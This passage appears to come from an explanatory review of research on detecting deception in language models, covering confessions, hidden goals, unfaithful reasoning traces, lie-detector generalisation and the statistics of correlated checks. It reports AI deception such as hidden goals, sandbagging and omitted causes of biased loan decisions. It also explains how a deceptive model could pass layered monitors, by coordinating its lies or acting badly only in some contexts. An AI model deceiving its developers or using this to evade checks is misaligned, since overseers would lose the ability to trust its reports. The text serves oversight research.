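But confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning trace. Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession can draw on the activations behind its original answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They haven't yet tested how much this helps.

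### Goals that nobody installed

In all the experiments on hidden goals and secrets, researchers supplied what the model had to hide. Li and colleagues put the hidden objective in the prompt, so GPT-4.1 could confess by repeating what it had read, and it did so whether or not it had achieved the objective. A goal that a model acquired during training wouldn't appear in any prompt, and the model might not be able to describe it even if it tried to answer honestly.

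Such a goal could also look different inside the model. Cywiński and colleagues trained their models in a single short stage, and say that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a network, making them harder to extract. Cooney and colleagues warn that their models probably still resemble models following written instructions, because they learned from transcripts produced by such models.

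Most of these model organisms also had no reason of their own to keep a secret. The one that tried to protect animals is a partial exception, because its instructions said that users would abandon it if they saw its aim, which would reduce its influence. It still wrote about the aim in its trace because the same instructions told it to. If ordinary training had led a model to want its release, and the model knew that its developers read its trace, it would have a reason to hide that aim in the trace as well as in its answers.

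Confession training might not remove that reason. OpenAI doesn't lower the model's reward for what it confesses, but a developer who learned of a hidden goal would presumably try to train it away. Rewarding honest reports might still prevent a model from learning to conceal such a goal. OpenAI's tests can't show whether it would, because they measured how well the model reported bad behaviour that the researchers already knew how to look for.

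Researchers can't easily study a model that hides its secret in every layer, because they need some evidence of the truth before they can call its denial a lie. Cooney and colleagues suggest that making a belief detectable by one method could make it easier to detect by others. If so, tests on models with a visible secret would overstate how well the same detectors work on models whose secret isn't visible. Cooney and colleagues propose training model organisms directly against the detectors as a next step. Training a model against only one detector and then testing it with the others could show whether learning to evade one helps it evade the rest.

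## What a contradiction between layers proves

Suppose the maths model submitted seven for question 7 and said it did its best, but in a fresh conversation the next day it counts six primes without difficulty. An honest model could contradict itself in the same way, so before concluding that the model lied, its developer needs to know how often honest models do so.

The simplest innocent cause of a contradiction is chance. A language model's answers depend partly on random sampling, so the same model can get a question wrong once and right the next time. A bias towards one kind of answer can also cause contradictions. Shi and colleagues describe research in which models gave logically contradictory justifications on ordinary prompts because they were biased towards yes or no. A model biased towards yes might agree that one river is longer than another, and also agree when asked whether the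 second is longer than the first.

### Causes a model doesn't report

A model's explanation can also conflict with its behaviour because the model doesn't know why it gave an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes of unexpected behaviour by editing prompts and sampling new responses. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, explaining in its reasoning trace that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the show's position seems to have mattered more than its fame.

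The team also tested whether a model knows more about the causes of its behaviour than an outsider could learn. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and trained each to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. Earlier studies have produced conflicting results. But if this result holds more widely, a model that explains its answer is making an informed guess, so it isn't lying if the explanation is wrong.

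Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that reasoning traces also leave out causes of loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants with identical finances. When the sentence about religion in an application changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem in one trace and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that such gaps make traces less useful for oversight whether or not the model is concealing anything.

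Researchers differ over what happens in such traces. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes one kind of misleading trace as post-hoc reasoning, in which a model makes up steps to justify an answer it already has. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a more gradual process. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, supplied the opening sentences of a trace and let the model finish it.

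The more of the trace the researchers supplied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. The hint also made the model write "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often. They call this nudged reasoning and regard it as genuine but biased. An overseer who compared such a trace with the model's behaviour would find something missing, but might not find a lie in any sentence.

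Sometimes the trace mentions a cause that the answer leaves out. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its traces but in none of its answers. The paper compares this to models behaving differently when they think someone is monitoring them. However, an answer that leaves out a hint contains no false claim about it, and the model may have learned to keep its answers short.

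### Role-play, changed beliefs and reflexes

Smith and colleagues argue that it can be hard to tell which statement a model believes when it contradicts itself. If someone says a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it, the refusal is good evidence of what they think. A chatbot often only produces text, so there may be no action to compare with its words.

One innocent explanation is role-play. In a common honesty test, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent concealing a possible security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been speaking false lines as an actor does, without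 trying to deceive anyone.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini's claim to be Qwen is a sincere mistake, even though it contradicts what Gemini says in other conversations.

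Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a conversation can also change how a model's activations represent truth. They trained a probe to distinguish true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B, then replayed a conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma answered 78% of questions about the topic correctly without the conversation and none correctly after it.

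The probe's readings on those questions reversed too, so it now classified false answers as true. Its readings on general science questions stayed roughly the same. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not a deeper change in belief. They tested only a few conversations, but their results suggest that agreement between an answer and a probe doesn't prove the answer is true.

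Reflexes can also produce contradictions. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining gets it outside, without any idea what its owner believes. They raise the same doubt about a model that earned rewards for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, but lost rewards for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It could have been planning to hide its bias or simply have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries.

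A researcher can usually find out what a model believes by asking in several ways, but a model that is keeping up a lie may answer every question falsely. The researcher then has to infer its belief from other contexts, where the model might believe something different. Smith and colleagues expect clearer evidence from AI agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. They also accept that a stated intention to deceive in a reasoning trace is usually unambiguous.

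### Using contradictions to label lies

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Anthropic, tried to identify lies by looking for contradictions. They first asked a model a question in a neutral setting and recorded its answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure, for instance after telling the model that it managed a famous family's public image. If the new answer contradicted the recorded belief, they treated it as a possible lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

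GPT-5 then reviewed the labels, with access to the correct answers and details of each test, and changed about 25% of them. It changed 46% of the labels in tests of whether a model judges a message differently when told it wrote the message.

Chance explains some of the corrections. In tests of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original method counted a switch to the user's opinion as a lie. But adding an opinion to a prompt can change a model's answer at random, in either direction. Suppose 55 answers switch towards the user's opinion and 45 switch away. The original method would count 55 lies, although the difference suggests that the user's opinion caused only about ten of the switches.

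The corrected labels aren't certain either. The researchers told GPT-5 to compare each statement with the evidence and not to infer intent, so it could still have labelled a sincere change of belief as a lie. They also compared its verdicts with one person's on ten or fewer examples of each type, and the two agreed 60% to 100% of the time. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

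Google's Gemma 3 models were trained on labelled examples to answer whether they had lied. On the types of lie included in training, the average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. A detector trained on one kind of claimed inability could recognise sandbagging at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. This suggests that the detectors had learned to recognise particular settings rather than a general sign of deceit.

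Hopkins and colleagues think some of the responses labelled as lies may not have been lies. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught models that a star marked the correct answer. A model would then choose a wrong answer because it had a star, and justify the choice without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled this a lie. But if the computation that produces the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model is confabulating rather than lying, and training on such examples could not teach it to recognise its own lies.

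However, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, identified the labelled lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when the researchers simply asked about them. The examples must therefore have had something recognisable in common, which might have been dishonesty or the pressure to lie that was often visible in the prompt.

### How much a warning is worth

A contradiction is evidence of deception only to the extent that deceptive models contradict themselves more often than honest ones. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 1% of models deceive their developers, and that a check flags 80% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. The chance that a flagged model is deceptive is

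$$\frac{80}{80+990}\approx 7.5\%.$$

Now suppose the developer adds a second check that is just as accurate, and whose errors are independent of the first one's. Both would flag 64 deceptive models and 99 honest ones, so a model with two flags has a

$$\frac{64}{64+99}\approx 39\%$$

chance of being deceptive. Four independent flags, one from each layer, would raise the chance to about 98%. Independent checks can therefore be very persuasive together even if keeping a lie consistent costs the model nothing.

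Some contradictions are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose a check that looks only for traces containing a stated intention to deceive the developer catches 20% of deceptive models and flags one honest model in 1,000. It would flag 20 deceptive models and about ten honest ones, so a flagged model would have a 67% chance of being deceptive. This check misses most deceptive models, but one flag from it is stronger evidence than two independent flags from the earlier checks, because honest models rarely trigger it.

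### When checks make the same mistakes

Checks can also miss lies, and adding more of them helps less if they all miss the same ones. As another illustration, suppose two checks each miss 20% of deceptive models. If each misses a share $m$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

At a correlation of 0, the misses are independent, and the two checks together miss 4% of deceptive models. At 0.5 they miss 12%. At 1 they always miss the same models, so together they still miss 20%, as many as either check alone. The correlation would be negative if hiding from one check made a model easier for the other to catch, and the two together could then miss fewer than 4%.

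A single hidden goal can raise the correlation between the checks' misses, because a model that always gives the answers of an honest one may pass several checks for the same reason. Suppose 100 of 900 deceptive models do this well enough to pass any check, and each check independently misses a tenth of the other 800. Each check then misses 180 models, or 20%, and any two checks both miss 108, or 12%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

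More checks would barely help. Four fully independent checks with the same accuracy would together miss only one or two of the 900 models, but in this example they would still miss the 100 well-coordinated ones. Real models may not be able to coordinate this well, because those tested so far have little control over their activations. But a model could pass every check without that control if its bad disposition is active only in certain contexts.

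A shared innocent cause also makes false alarms more likely to occur together. After the conversation about chakras, both Gemma's answers and the probe's readings had reversed. An overseer who compared each with those from a fresh conversation would find two contradictions and might count them as independent warnings, even though both could have come from the same role-play.

The formula also applies to false alarms if $m$ is the share of honest models that each check flags. In the earlier example $m$ is 10%, so at a correlation of 0.5 both checks would flag 5.5% of honest models, or about 545. If the checks still caught deceptive models independently, two flags would mean only about a 10.5% chance of deception, compared with 39% if false alarms were also independent. At a correlation of 1, the chance would fall to 6%, lower than for a single flag, because requiring a second flag would rule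 out some deceptive models but no honest ones.

The developer therefore needs to know how often the checks fail together, not just how often each one fails. The developer could estimate how often they raise false alarms together by running them all on the same honest models in many situations, including long conversations and role-play. Measuring how often they miss the same lie is harder, because it requires models that are known to be lying, and researchers have struggled to verify what models believe, even those trained to lie.

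### When every layer agrees

Suppose the developer finds no contradiction. The maths model says it did its best, and its trace looks like an honest attempt. Its copies show the same weakness in arithmetic, and a probe gives the claim a low deception score.

A model may be honest but wrong about its own abilities if it fails a test automatically, without knowing it. Its reasoning and activations might then contain no sign of a lie, even though the developer is also wrong about what the model can do.

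The layers could also agree because the model is good at coordinating a lie. Any check that such a model can pass won't distinguish it from an honest one. Telling isolated copies different things about the stakes might expose a saboteur, but not a model that hides its goal and waits.

Finally, the checks may agree because they all respond to the same thing. A probe that detects a confident tone could agree with a judge that trusts confident answers, without either providing evidence of what the model believes. Access to activations doesn't necessarily prevent this. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools that describe a model's activations, and asked it to predict which changes to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The descriptions often repeated what was in the transcript and rarely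 identified what had caused the behaviour.

A developer can check whether a probe detects more than the text shows by testing it on identical statements that are true for one model and false for another, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. One of their probes distinguished the true statements from the false ones, so in that setting its agreement with a text-based check would be additional evidence of honesty. If a probe can't distinguish them, its agreement adds little to what the developer already learned from the text.
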